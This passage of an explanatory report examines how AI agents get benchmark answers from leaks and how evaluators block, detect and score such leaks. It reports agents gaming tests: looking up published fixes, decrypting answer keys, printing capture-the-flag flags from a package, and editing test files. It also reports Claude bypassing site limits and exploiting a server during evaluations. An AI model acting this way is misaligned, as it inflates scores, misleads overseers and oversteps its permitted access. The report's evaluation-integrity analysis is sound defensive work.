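| Prices on upscale.com | `https:upscale.comprices` | None | Opened |
| A dataset at Hugging Face's short address | `https:hf.codatasets` | `hf.co` | Refused |
| A shop at northhf.com | `https:northhf.comshop` | `hf.co` | Refused by mistake |
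| A student's advice on final exams | `https:college.examplemy-last-exam` | `last-exam` | Refused by mistake |
| An archived Hugging Face page | `https:archive.examplehttps:huggingface.codatasets` | `huggingface.co` | Refused |
| A blocked paper, copied to a university library | `https:library.examplepapers17.pdf` | None | Opened |

The shop's address matches because "hf.com" begins with "hf.co". Every domain that ends in "hf.com" also matches, and so does a file called `hf.config` on any site. A colon in front of the pattern, as in the one for Scale AI, would prevent both mistakes. Looking anywhere in the address does help catch the archived page, because some archives include the original address in their own.

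Patterns for single pages are more likely to let a leak through. The entry for a paper on ResearchGate, a site where academics share their work, includes the "www" at the start of the address. A request without the "www" doesn't match, although it should lead to the same paper. The block then works only if the site redirects the request to the full address and the tool checks again. A copy on another site gets through unless another pattern matches it.

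Han and colleagues used a similar method to count leaks, but their published code has different weaknesses. For Humanity's Last Exam, it looks for addresses that contain both "huggingface" and "hle", so it would count a Hugging Face dataset with "athletes" or "Kathleen" in its address. The search is case-sensitive, so it would miss a copy whose address contains only "HLE". It would also miss the short `hf.co` addresses.

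A blocklist of specific pages covers only known leaks. A new mirror stays accessible until an evaluator finds it, often by reading a transcript in which an agent used it. Publishing the list saves other evaluators that work, but it also shows readers where answers have appeared. An agent tested without the same blocks could find the list in the system card.

### What blocking costs

Blocking a whole site removes its useful pages along with the leaks. Hugging Face hosts documentation as well as datasets. Qiita, a Japanese site on Anthropic's list, has programming tutorials, and StuDocu and Course Hero have lecture notes. Any of these might help an agent with an expert-level question.

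Blocking Hugging Face probably does little harm on Humanity's Last Exam, since Han and colleagues' agents did poorly when it was the only site they could search. Blocking a large server of scientific papers would do far more damage, which is presumably why Anthropic blocks two papers by address and leaves the rest of the server open. Anthropic also leaves GitHub open, including the repository with the test's official scoring code.

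Blocking does more harm in BrowseComp, because the evidence for an obscure question may exist on only one page. An evaluator might block an entire blogging site to remove the post that leaks Ilse Varnholt's name. If the only description of Varnholt's guide to mosses is on another blog there, an honest agent can no longer check that part of the question, so the block also makes the question harder.

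Scores on the same benchmark are also harder to compare when developers use different blocklists, because their agents can reach different parts of the web. Anthropic's card includes its blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam but not the one for BrowseComp, so another developer cannot reproduce the BrowseComp conditions from the card.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by treating a suspicious address only as a reason to read the transcript. The results from Wang and colleagues show why that reading is necessary. On MedXpertQA, 994 questions had at least one suspicious address in the search results, but the agent found an explicit answer for only 23 of them (2.3 per cent). Even on MedMCQA, which had the most leaks, the share was 33 per cent. An evaluator who marked every question with a suspicious address wrong would mostly be penalising agents for what the search engine returned.

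The scores also support this. Questions with a suspicious address had a higher average score than the others on four of the six tests and a lower average on the other two.

### How well reviewers find leaks

A detector can raise false alarms, which lower its precision (the share of flagged cases that are real leaks), or miss leaks, which lowers its recall (the share of real leaks that it flags).

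Wang and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro the question, the correct answer and the text the agent had retrieved. They told it to report a leak only if the text contained long passages of the question word for word, with the correct answer next to them. A similar medical case with a different patient age or test result didn't count, and neither did the exact question without an answer or a textbook passage from which a reader could work out the answer.

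On Medbullets, the detector had 100 per cent precision and 83.3 per cent recall, measured against human labels for the first 160 questions. It found only ten explicit leaks in all 298 questions, so the recall figure must come from catching either five out of six leaks or ten out of twelve. Even with twelve leaks, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent.

On MedQA, the researchers checked only the 39 cases that the detector had flagged. Of these, 37 were real leaks, a precision of 94.87 per cent (the paper's text gives 94.85). Nobody read the unflagged transcripts, so there is no recall figure. Anthropic's procedure for Humanity's Last Exam has the same gap.

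An evaluator can narrow the gap by having people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If they read 300 and find no leaks, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the unflagged runs contain one. This takes 50 hours at ten minutes per transcript. On a test with 2,500 questions, 1 per cent could still mean 25 leaked answers, enough to raise the score by a percentage point.

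Programming tests provide better evidence. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of coding problems on which agents could easily cheat, for instance by writing the expected outputs into their programs or editing the test files. They compared language-model judges with human review, a check for edited files, and extra tests hidden from the agent. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. The use of a leaked BrowseComp answer is often just as clear, because the transcript contains the page the agent took it from.

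The decrypted answer key is harder to detect automatically. A program that searches the retrieved pages for the question's wording would find nothing, because the readable text appeared only after the agent ran its own code. A human or model reviewer needs to see that code and its output as well as the web pages.

Outsiders often have much less evidence. For the commercial agents in their study, Wang and colleagues could see only the final answer, a summary and the addresses of the pages visited. They had to match the questions against those pages and check the results by hand. They want companies to provide the search queries and intermediate evidence too, so users can check whether an answer came from research or from a leak.

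Automatic review also costs money. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on the judging model, more than half of what they spent running their main agent. Paying people to read tens of thousands of search steps would still cost far more.

### What to do with a confirmed leak

After reviewers confirm a leak, they must decide how to score the question. They can mark the answer wrong, run the question again with the leak blocked, or leave it out of the total. Anthropic used the first two on BrowseComp. The choice changed each team's score by less than one percentage point, but it can determine the result when leaks are common.

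For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described that bug-fixing test as increasingly contaminated and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. But the bugs in SWE-bench Pro also have published fixes. Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that an auditing agent read transcripts from this test and found that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, had looked up the fix in 63 per cent of the tasks it passed.

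Cursor then ran the test again with restricted internet access and without the projects' later history. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. The table compares Opus 4.8's two measured scores with the scores other rules would have produced, calculated from the 63 per cent figure.

| Treatment of the retrieved fixes | Opus 4.8's score |
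|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 87.1% |
| Run the test again with access restricted | 73.0% |
| Leave those tasks out | 71.4% |
| Mark them wrong | 32.2% |

Marking the retrieved fixes wrong would have cut the score by 55 points, to 32 per cent, but restricting access cut it by only 14, to 73 per cent. If the restrictions affected only the tasks with retrieved fixes, the model solved about three quarters of those tasks again without looking up the answer. A score of 32 per cent would therefore have badly understated its ability. The 73 per cent may also be slightly too low, since the restrictions could have kept the model from reading ordinary documentation.

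In this case, leaving the tasks out happens to give almost the same result as the rerun. This method works only if the omitted tasks are about as difficult as the rest. If agents look up answers mainly when they are stuck, it removes the hardest tasks and makes the score too high.

A rerun gives a better estimate than marking flagged answers wrong when the evaluator can block the leak, as on BrowseComp. Marking them wrong does little harm when there are only a few, as on Humanity's Last Exam. Whichever rule evaluators choose, they should publish the number of flagged answers so that readers can apply a different rule.

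### Filters, audits and disclosure

Han and colleagues recommend using several checks at once, a "Swiss cheese model" in which each check misses some cases but together they miss few. They suggest that developers filter search results in more than one way, search the retrieved text for exact questions from the test, and have both models and people look for misuse in the transcripts.

Suppose an agent finds leaked answers to 50 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A blocklist that stops 80 per cent of them leaves ten, and a reviewer with 83 per cent recall finds about eight of those. The remaining two can raise the score by no more than 0.08 percentage points. This assumes that the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. For example, an unknown mirror gets past the blocklist, but a reviewer can still recognise the question on the page. But a decrypted file from an unknown mirror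 could get past both the blocklist and a reviewer that looks only at web pages.

Han and colleagues also advised testers to prefer benchmarks built for web research, such as BrowseComp, over general knowledge tests when measuring search agents. This is still sound advice about what to measure, but it did not protect the answers. In the same paper, seven months before the BrowseComp case, they warned that more capable agents might get past gating or encryption.

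Finally, they recommend that developers describe their filters and audits and report the scores they get after using them. Companies that don't want to release full transcripts could publish abridged ones. Without such reports, a careful developer is at a disadvantage. If two companies have equally good agents and only one removes leaked answers, that company will publish the lower score, and readers will conclude that its agent is worse.

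### The argument for reading the logs

In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues argued more broadly that an agent's score isn't credible unless someone has analysed the logs, by which they mean the agent's instructions, its actions and how the grader reached its decision. They say a score alone cannot support the common conclusions that the agent has the ability being tested, that the ability will carry over to real work, or that the agent is safe to use.

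Leaked answers make scores too high, but reading logs can also uncover scores that are too low. The researchers examined the airline tasks of TAU-bench, giving an agent credit for a task only if it passed on all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the leading agents' results nearly 50 per cent too low. In an example from METR, a scoring bug had lowered a model's result by 16 per cent.

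The BrowseComp case supports the argument by Kirgis and colleagues that better benchmarks would not remove the need to read transcripts, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut and more capable agents will probably find more creative ones.

Kirgis and colleagues also reject the objection that only results matter, because some problems never show in the result. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it, although the two differ greatly in safety.

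Critics can also point out that log analysis produces errors of its own. Kirgis and colleagues accept that its methods are imperfect and that it isn't enough for a trustworthy evaluation, but they argue that it provides information the score cannot and costs much less than running more tests. The evidence on detectors supports their argument, provided evaluators report how many leaks their reviewers miss as well as how many they find.

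The argument that reading transcripts is necessary is convincing for tests on the open web, where an agent can copy answers. It is less convincing as a rule for every kind of test. If an agent has no internet access and its workspace contains no known answers, reading its transcripts is less urgent, though the workspace may hold a leak that nobody has noticed.

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what they are looking for before they start, because different purposes require different evidence. Someone looking for dangerous behaviour may need only a few confirmed incidents. False alarms are easy to check by hand when the behaviour is rare, so the main aim should be to avoid missing cases. Correcting a score requires an accurate count, which both false alarms and missed cases distort. Deciding whether an agent broke a rule also requires the full instructions, since the same search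 may be allowed in one test and forbidden in another.

### New rules for coding tests

Some developers and benchmark maintainers have already changed their practices. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (May 2026) from Poolside, a company that makes coding models, reports that all four of its main agent benchmarks were open to cheating. Three were from the SWE-bench family, and the fourth was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Agents could find solutions on the web or in the task images, which are packaged copies of the software environment they worked in. Some images contained the project's later history, including the fix.

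Poolside removed that history from the affected images, ran all its tests on the repaired versions and offered the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers. Sharing the repairs lets other developers test under the same conditions. To catch other shortcuts, including web searches for solutions, Poolside built a model-based judge and ran it on every evaluation transcript. After also reviewing the results by hand, the company found no significant cheating.

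Terminal-Bench changed the rules of its public leaderboard after finding several problems with submissions. Its maintainers treat a model's actions differently from those of the people who submit it. If a model finds a solution on the internet, that attempt scores zero. If the submitters alter the test or give their agent information about particular tasks, the maintainers remove the whole submission.

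The cases they list show why both rules are needed. The agent ForgeCode had downloaded solutions and put them in a file of instructions for itself, so the maintainers changed those scores to zero. QuantFlow had uploaded the test files with its agent and said this was an accident. The maintainers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. OpenBlock had stored solutions inside its agent's program in encrypted form, which hid the answers from the people checking the agent. It apologised publicly after the maintainers took its entry down.

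Submitters must now provide transcripts of all successful attempts, and a judging agent reads every one. Companies can challenge its findings. The maintainers also promised to publish the judge so that submitters could check their own runs first. That makes the process fairer, although a dishonest submitter could use the judge to find out which shortcuts it misses.

Checking only successful attempts is enough to correct a score, because a failed attempt adds nothing to the score. But it would miss an agent that searched for the answers and failed, as Opus 4.6 did in 16 of its BrowseComp runs. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, with repaired tasks, more suitable time and memory limits, and fewer tasks that nearly every agent can solve.

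## Testing agents on a closed copy of the web

A blocklist fails when it omits a page that leaks an answer. Some researchers avoid this problem by saving a fixed collection of documents and giving the agent a search tool that returns only those documents. For the lighthouse question, the collection would include Ilse Varnholt's obituary, the chess records and a page about the ferry, along with pages about other keepers and other guides to mosses. It would not include the blogger's post, and nobody could add a new leak by posting another copy online.

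The tool that opens pages also has to be limited to the saved copy. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), each search returns five documents, each with an identification number, the original web address and a snippet. The agent opens a document by its number, and the tool returns the saved text without visiting the web address.

### Building BrowseComp-Plus

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus this way in 2025. To find pages that support BrowseComp's answers, they first gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to split the question into clues and find a web page supporting each one. The model failed to provide evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions. For another 137, the researchers could not download at least one of the pages, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. That left 1,005 questions.

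Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. They marked the passages that supported each clue and judged whether the pages together were enough to answer the whole question. If the pages were not enough, the students searched for more evidence for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They also labelled the documents that contained the final answer. In the end, 830 questions passed, about two thirds of the original test.

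A collection containing only the evidence would be too easy to search, so the researchers added misleading pages. They had another model, GPT-4o, break each question into about seven simpler queries. They then searched Google for each query and downloaded up to 100 results. A query about lighthouse keepers who wrote on natural history, for example, would bring in many pages about the wrong people. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about six documents with evidence and 76 misleading ones.

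### Separating search from reasoning

Because the collection is fixed, researchers can change the retriever, the software that selects documents for a query, and leave everything else the same. Chen and colleagues compared several retrievers. BM25, a long-established method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model, represents each text as a list of numbers and selects documents whose numbers are close to the query's, so it can match a page about bryophytes to a query about mosses even if they share no words.

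| Model | Score with BM25 | Score with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question, BM25 | Searches per question, Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
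| Search-R1 | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

With the better retriever, GPT-5 answered 118 more questions correctly and searched slightly less. The retriever also changed how the models ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4 with BM25 but more than 7 points lower with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On the live web, agents from different companies often use different search engines, so a tester cannot easily tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better search engine.

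Chen and colleagues also skipped the search entirely and gave two models all the evidence for each question.

| What the model had | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Search with BM25 | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| Search with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 35.4% | 10.4% |
| The same search, plus a tool that opens whole documents | 43.6% | 11.7% |
| All the evidence, with no need to search | 93.5% | 83.3% |

Qwen3-32B, an older open model, could answer most of the questions once it had the right documents. Its main weakness was searching, which it did less than once per question on average. BrowseComp's original scores cannot separate poor searching from poor reasoning, because a model that never found the evidence gets the same mark as one that found it and reasoned badly.

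The 2025 scores are now old. Chen and colleagues repeated the main ones in the peer-reviewed version of their paper in July 2026, but newer agents do well with much smaller models. In December 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released DR-Tulu2-4B, an agent with 4 billion parameters. According to Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), it scored 53.1 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, behind another open agent at 53.6 per cent. The difference is about four questions. Search-R1, with 32 billion parameters, scored 10.4 per cent in 2025, though the two tests may have used different settings.

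### How repeatable the results are

A fixed collection and retriever return the same documents for the same query, so another laboratory can rerun the test under the same conditions. Results from the live web can change from week to week. Local searches also cost far less than searches through a commercial service, which matters to university researchers.

The agent may still choose different queries each time it attempts a question. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), which tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus across several languages, reports only one run for each combination of agent, retriever and collection because more runs would have cost too much. The large differences in its results are probably real, but one run isn't enough to estimate how much a score would vary by chance. Even without that variation, a score of 70 per cent on 830 questions has a standard error of about 1.6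 points.

Laboratories also have to mark answers the same way. Chen and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) names Qwen3-32B as the judge in the official procedure, and anyone can download that model and keep using the same version. *CAFE* (2026) instead reports how often the answer matched the reference exactly, and its small agent scored 7.7 per cent. A judge might have accepted some answers that exact matching rejected, so this figure does not belong in a ranking with the official scores.

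### A smaller and older web

The collection has about 120 documents for each question, while the live web has billions of pages. Chen and colleagues tested whether the collection's size mattered by adding documents from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages. This brought the collection to 9.77 million documents, about 97 times its original size (the paper says "roughly 10 times"). With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4 to 7.1 per cent and Search-R1's from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent.

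The researchers concluded that the larger collection did not change how the agents and retrievers ranked, but the evidence is thin. They tested only two weak agents, which had tied on the original collection when using the better retriever. With BM25, the two changed places, though they were so close that this could easily be chance. The experiment shows little about how a strong agent such as GPT-5 would cope with more distractions.

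Later papers have tried larger collections. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) adds 900,000 FineWeb-Edu pages, making the collection about ten times larger. *CORE* (2026) includes a test that pairs the BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million web documents. Other researchers had assembled those documents independently of the benchmark, so searching them is more like real web research, but the evidence for a particular question may be missing.

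*CORE* also uses 232 questions derived from BrowseComp whose evidence is on Wikipedia. Its agents search about 6 million articles saved on 1 November 2023, some 17 months before BrowseComp appeared, so none of the articles can contain an answer copied from the test. An old snapshot gives stronger protection than a search engine's date filter, which can let in older pages that have been updated since.

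Saved pages go out of date, however. If the harbour company renames Varnholt's ferry, the collection still has the old name, so the answer key stays correct, but the agent never has to notice that a source is old. To ask about later events, someone has to collect and check new documents.

A closed collection also leaves out much of the work of browsing, such as dealing with broken links, slow pages and a site's own search form. In the main BrowseComp-Plus tests, the agent could not open documents and saw only the first 512 tokens of each search result. For about 13 per cent of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document labelled as containing it. A later option to open whole documents fixes this, but the agent can still reach only the pages saved in the collection.

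The choice of questions may make the test easier too. Chen and colleagues dropped many questions because o3 or the students could not find enough evidence, even though o3 already had the answers. The dropped questions probably include some of BrowseComp's hardest. The selection may also have helped o3, one of the agents they later tested, because every remaining question had passed through its search for evidence.

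### Leaks that a closed collection does not stop

A closed collection can contain leaked answers. The misleading pages in BrowseComp-Plus came from Google in 2025, after BrowseComp was public, and could have included a page that repeated a BrowseComp question. Such a leak is easier to fix than one on the live web because a maintainer can search all 100,195 documents for the wording of the 830 questions, remove any copies and know that no new ones will appear.

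A closed collection does not stop a model from using answers it learned in training. Some researchers deliberately train agents on this benchmark. *TreeFlex* (2026) uses a split of BrowseComp-Plus with 680 questions for training and 150 for testing, and sets aside 64 of the training questions to check progress. Testing on the separate 150 is sound. But the remaining 616 training questions make up 74 per cent of BrowseComp-Plus and nearly half of the original BrowseComp, so an agent trained on them would get an inflated score on either full test.

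The document labels offer a partial check on whether an agent found its answer by searching. If an agent answers correctly without retrieving any document labeled as containing the answer, it may have remembered the answer, guessed it, or found it in a document that the students did not label, so a reviewer still needs to read the transcript. The check misses an agent that remembers the name Ilse Varnholt, searches for it straight away and finds the obituary, because that agent has retrieved the right document.

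An agent can most directly get around a closed collection by using another tool that has an internet connection. Chen and colleagues released all the data for BrowseComp-Plus, so its answers are public, like BrowseComp's. An agent with a connected code tool could download either set, much as Opus 4.6 did. In *T-Search* (2026), every agent searches only the fixed collection, and the researchers also left out one agent's tool for running Python code.

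Evaluators cannot always remove tools such as the command line. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), for example, tests agents that use a command line to explore the BrowseComp-Plus documents without an ordinary search index. In such tests, the evaluator has to cut off the machine's internet access and store the answer file where the agent cannot read it. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends running agents without internet access by default and verifying this before every evaluation, and the same precaution makes sense here.

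### Whether simulated search can replace the live web

The agent DR-Tulu2-4B provides evidence on whether an agent that practises on saved pages can work on the live web. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that one training run can involve about 10 million searches. In a comparison, the search service cost $4,548 for training on the live web and $17.52 for training in simulation, and the average wait for search results per attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

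In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues describe how they built the simulation. The first author, Zijian Chen, also led BrowseComp-Plus. They start with a set of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. A research agent explores the documents from each seed and writes a question with a way to grade the answer. The software then predicts what an agent would search for when answering it, downloads the matching web pages once, and adds them to the collection.

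The researchers tested the trained agents on the live web. The model averaged 27.5 per cent before this training, 35.4 per cent after training with live search and 38.2 per cent after training in simulation. The researchers conclude that there is no "sim-to-real gap", meaning that agents perform no worse when they move from the simulation to the real web. Earlier researchers had found such a gap, so the result may depend on how carefully the collection is built. Adding the predicted pages worked better than using a ready-made collection such as Wikipedia.

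This is good evidence that saved pages can be used to train an agent, but not that they can replace the live web in a test. To replace it, scores on saved pages would have to predict scores on the live web, or at least rank agents in the same order. The best retriever for training may also be a poor choice for testing. The researchers found that training with a weaker retriever made the agent search more persistently and do better on the live web. In a test, a weaker retriever lowers the score, as GPT-5's results with BM25 show.

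DR-Tulu2-4B scored 44.6 per cent on BrowseComp and 53.1 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus. Part of this difference must come from the questions, since BrowseComp-Plus leaves out 436 of them. Assuming both tests used their full sets, the missing questions would explain the whole gap if the agent answered about 28 per cent of them correctly and did equally well on the other 830 with either kind of search. That is plausible if the missing questions are harder. But the saved collection could also be easier to search than the web, and we can't separate the two explanations using these scores alone.

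A direct test would be to run several agents on the same 830 questions twice, first on the live web with known leaks blocked and then on the saved collection. If the agents ranked in the same order both times, developers would have good reason to use the cheaper closed test for comparisons. They would still need some live testing to find out how an agent handles real websites.

### Anthropic's suspension of live access

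In October 2026 Anthropic stopped giving its models live internet access in internal evaluations because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The decision was not a response to the BrowseComp case, in which the model had read public files. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the suspension would last until the company could guarantee control of its agents.

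Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

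A properly closed collection would prevent such actions during a test, because the agent would have no real form to submit and no outside server to reach. Developers therefore have a reason to use one even when they are not worried about leaked answers. While the suspension lasts, Anthropic cannot run BrowseComp on the live web as an internal evaluation. It could run BrowseComp-Plus instead, but the results would not be directly comparable with the scores it published for Opus 4.6, because both the questions and the search tool would differ.

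## New questions and withheld answers

A closed collection blocks access to leaked answers by keeping agents off the live web. Maintainers who want to test agents on the live web can instead replace the questions before the answers spread, or keep the answers private.

### Questions from the last 90 days

In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduced 335 BrowseComp-style questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. They were more concerned about agents that search only to confirm an answer they already suspect than about leaked answer keys.

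The researchers ran three experiments on existing tests to see how often agents work this way. In the first, they gave each model four attempts at every question without any tools, and counted a question as answered if any attempt was right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4 per cent of BrowseComp and MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 per cent.

Next they took the labelled documents of BrowseComp-Plus, removed every one that supported a correct answer, left the misleading ones, and let six models search what remained. The models averaged 6.2 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent without search. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation.

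The instructions may explain part of that drop. Without tools, the models were told to make their best guess when uncertain, but with search, most were told to cross-check information against credible sources. An agent that finds no support for Varnholt and declines to give the name scores zero, even though a careful researcher would do the same.

Finally, the researchers traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. Human researchers also follow hunches, so this alone is not a serious fault. More worryingly, when a search did return supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

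To build the new test, the researchers collected recent events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. They discarded famous events, which models may learn about quickly, and facts that might change, such as a film's total earnings. This cut 459,000 news articles to about 1,000. Writers then turned the remaining events into multi-step questions, each with at least one recent clue. In a new version of the lighthouse question, the recent clue might be a ferry that the harbour company named six weeks ago.

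Reviewers checked the evidence and whether four models, each run eight times, had suggested other correct answers. They also searched for older pages, and dropped a question if these could replace all the recent ones. Three more people then tried each remaining question, which was kept only if none of them solved it within 30 minutes. If all three spent the full 30 minutes on each of the 335 questions, this check alone took about 500 person-hours.

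Without tools, every model scored below 2 per cent. The table shows the scores with search, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
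| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The paper describes the falls in score as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores it reports fell by 14 to 36. The new questions do not seem to be harder for people. A separate group of human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30 per cent of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31 per cent of the new ones. The agents finished many BrowseComp questions after only a few searches, but these short runs largely disappeared on the new test. Memory therefore probably accounts for much of the fall in scores, though some of it could come from the search service all the agents shared, which may cover new pages less well than old ones.

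The researchers also overstate their case when they argue that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on new questions. The four best models on the new test were all among the top five on BrowseComp, and most of the difference between the two rankings comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on the new test. Without it, the rank correlation between the two tests is above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order.

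New questions avoid existing leaks, but their answers can leak later. The researchers published the dataset on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues' agents had found copies of other tests. Newer models may also have learned the relevant facts in training. The test therefore needs to be replaced regularly, but the researchers acknowledge that relying on expert writers and reviewers makes it expensive to expand.

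### Live security competitions

Public solutions are an even larger problem for security tests. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, measured the effect on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges from 2017 to 2023. They gave an existing agent, D-CIPHER, a web search tool and had it begin each challenge with a search, as human contestants often do. Across three models and 180 challenges, the number of solutions rose from 68 to 130, which raised the success rate from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent.

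The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other 8. In one run, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and printed the one it needed. These cases could account for all 62 extra solutions, although the agent might have solved some of the challenges anyway.

Removing web search would make the test less realistic, since looking up techniques is a normal part of security work. Lee and colleagues therefore switched to live competitions, whose challenges are new and have no published solutions yet.

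Entering several agents in one competition under separate accounts would add extra teams to the public scoreboard and distort the rankings. If the agents shared an account, the first to solve a challenge would make it appear solved to the others. CTFusion solves both problems with a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the competition's server. The proxy keeps a separate record for each agent, sends the server only the first correct flag for each challenge, and checks later submissions itself.

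Three models running in two agents solved 6.3 per cent of the challenges from five competitions held in 2025, compared with 14.4 per cent of those in the old collection. Neither agent had the added search tool, so the gap is not evidence about answers found online. The models may have learned solutions to the old challenges in training, or the new challenges may be harder. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, suggest that the two sets are similarly difficult, but the researchers call these ratings a coarse measure. The low success rates are out of date because the models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old.

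*Position* (2025) calls AI competitions the gold standard for rigorous testing of generative AI, partly because they can use tasks unlike anything in the training data. But once a competition ends and contestants publish their solutions, its tasks become as exposed as those in the old collection.

OpenAI has also used recent material to check a suspiciously good result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in September 2026 that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have seen those flaws before, OpenAI built another version using 20 flaws from June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0 per cent. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so the 61-point difference does not measure the effect of past exposure. Unlike the original, the new test leaves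 room to measure improvement.

### Private tests

A maintainer can keep the whole test private and run every model itself. *M-GATE* does this, publishing the scores and a small set of sample questions written for the benchmark but never used. It argues that readers can trust the scores without seeing the real questions because it checked its grading models against professional annotators. That check addresses doubts about the grading more than doubts about the questions. Outsiders could find a mistake in BrowseComp's answer key because they could read the key. With a private test, they have to rely on the maintainer or, as *TRUCE* (2024) recommends, on an independent auditor.

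The questions still have to reach the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question, and the maintainer must trust the developer not to use them. *TRUCE* points out that even a well-meaning developer may struggle to recognise benchmark questions and filter them out of its training data.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, reduces this risk by keeping two hidden sets. It uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and requires their developers to agree not to retain the data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still acknowledges "some risk of leakage" for these 120 tasks. Another 120 tasks are fully private, and systems attempting them have no internet access. This restriction excludes any model that runs only on its developer's servers, so ARC Prize cannot use its best-protected tasks to test many of the models that people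 most want to compare.

A web research test is harder to keep private. ARC Prize can test systems offline because its puzzles do not require the internet, but a browsing agent reveals part of the question in each search, and reveals possible answers when it checks them. Even if the model's developer retained nothing, the search company's records could contain most of the lighthouse question and the name Ilse Varnholt. A private version of BrowseComp would therefore also need an agreement with the search company.

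Maintainers can keep the tasks secret but publish how they run them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private tasks with a standard harness and 98.6 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own methods for preserving its earlier reasoning. Both runs used the highest reasoning setting. The first cost about $26,000 and the second about $17,000. Because ARC Prize published both results and its testing code, readers can see how much the harness matters without seeing the tasks.

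### Hidden answers and repeated scores

Another option is to publish the questions, withhold the answers and score submissions on the maintainer's server. An agent then has no official answer key to find, but it can still find solutions that people have posted. Outsiders must also trust the maintainer to have the right answers and score submissions fairly.

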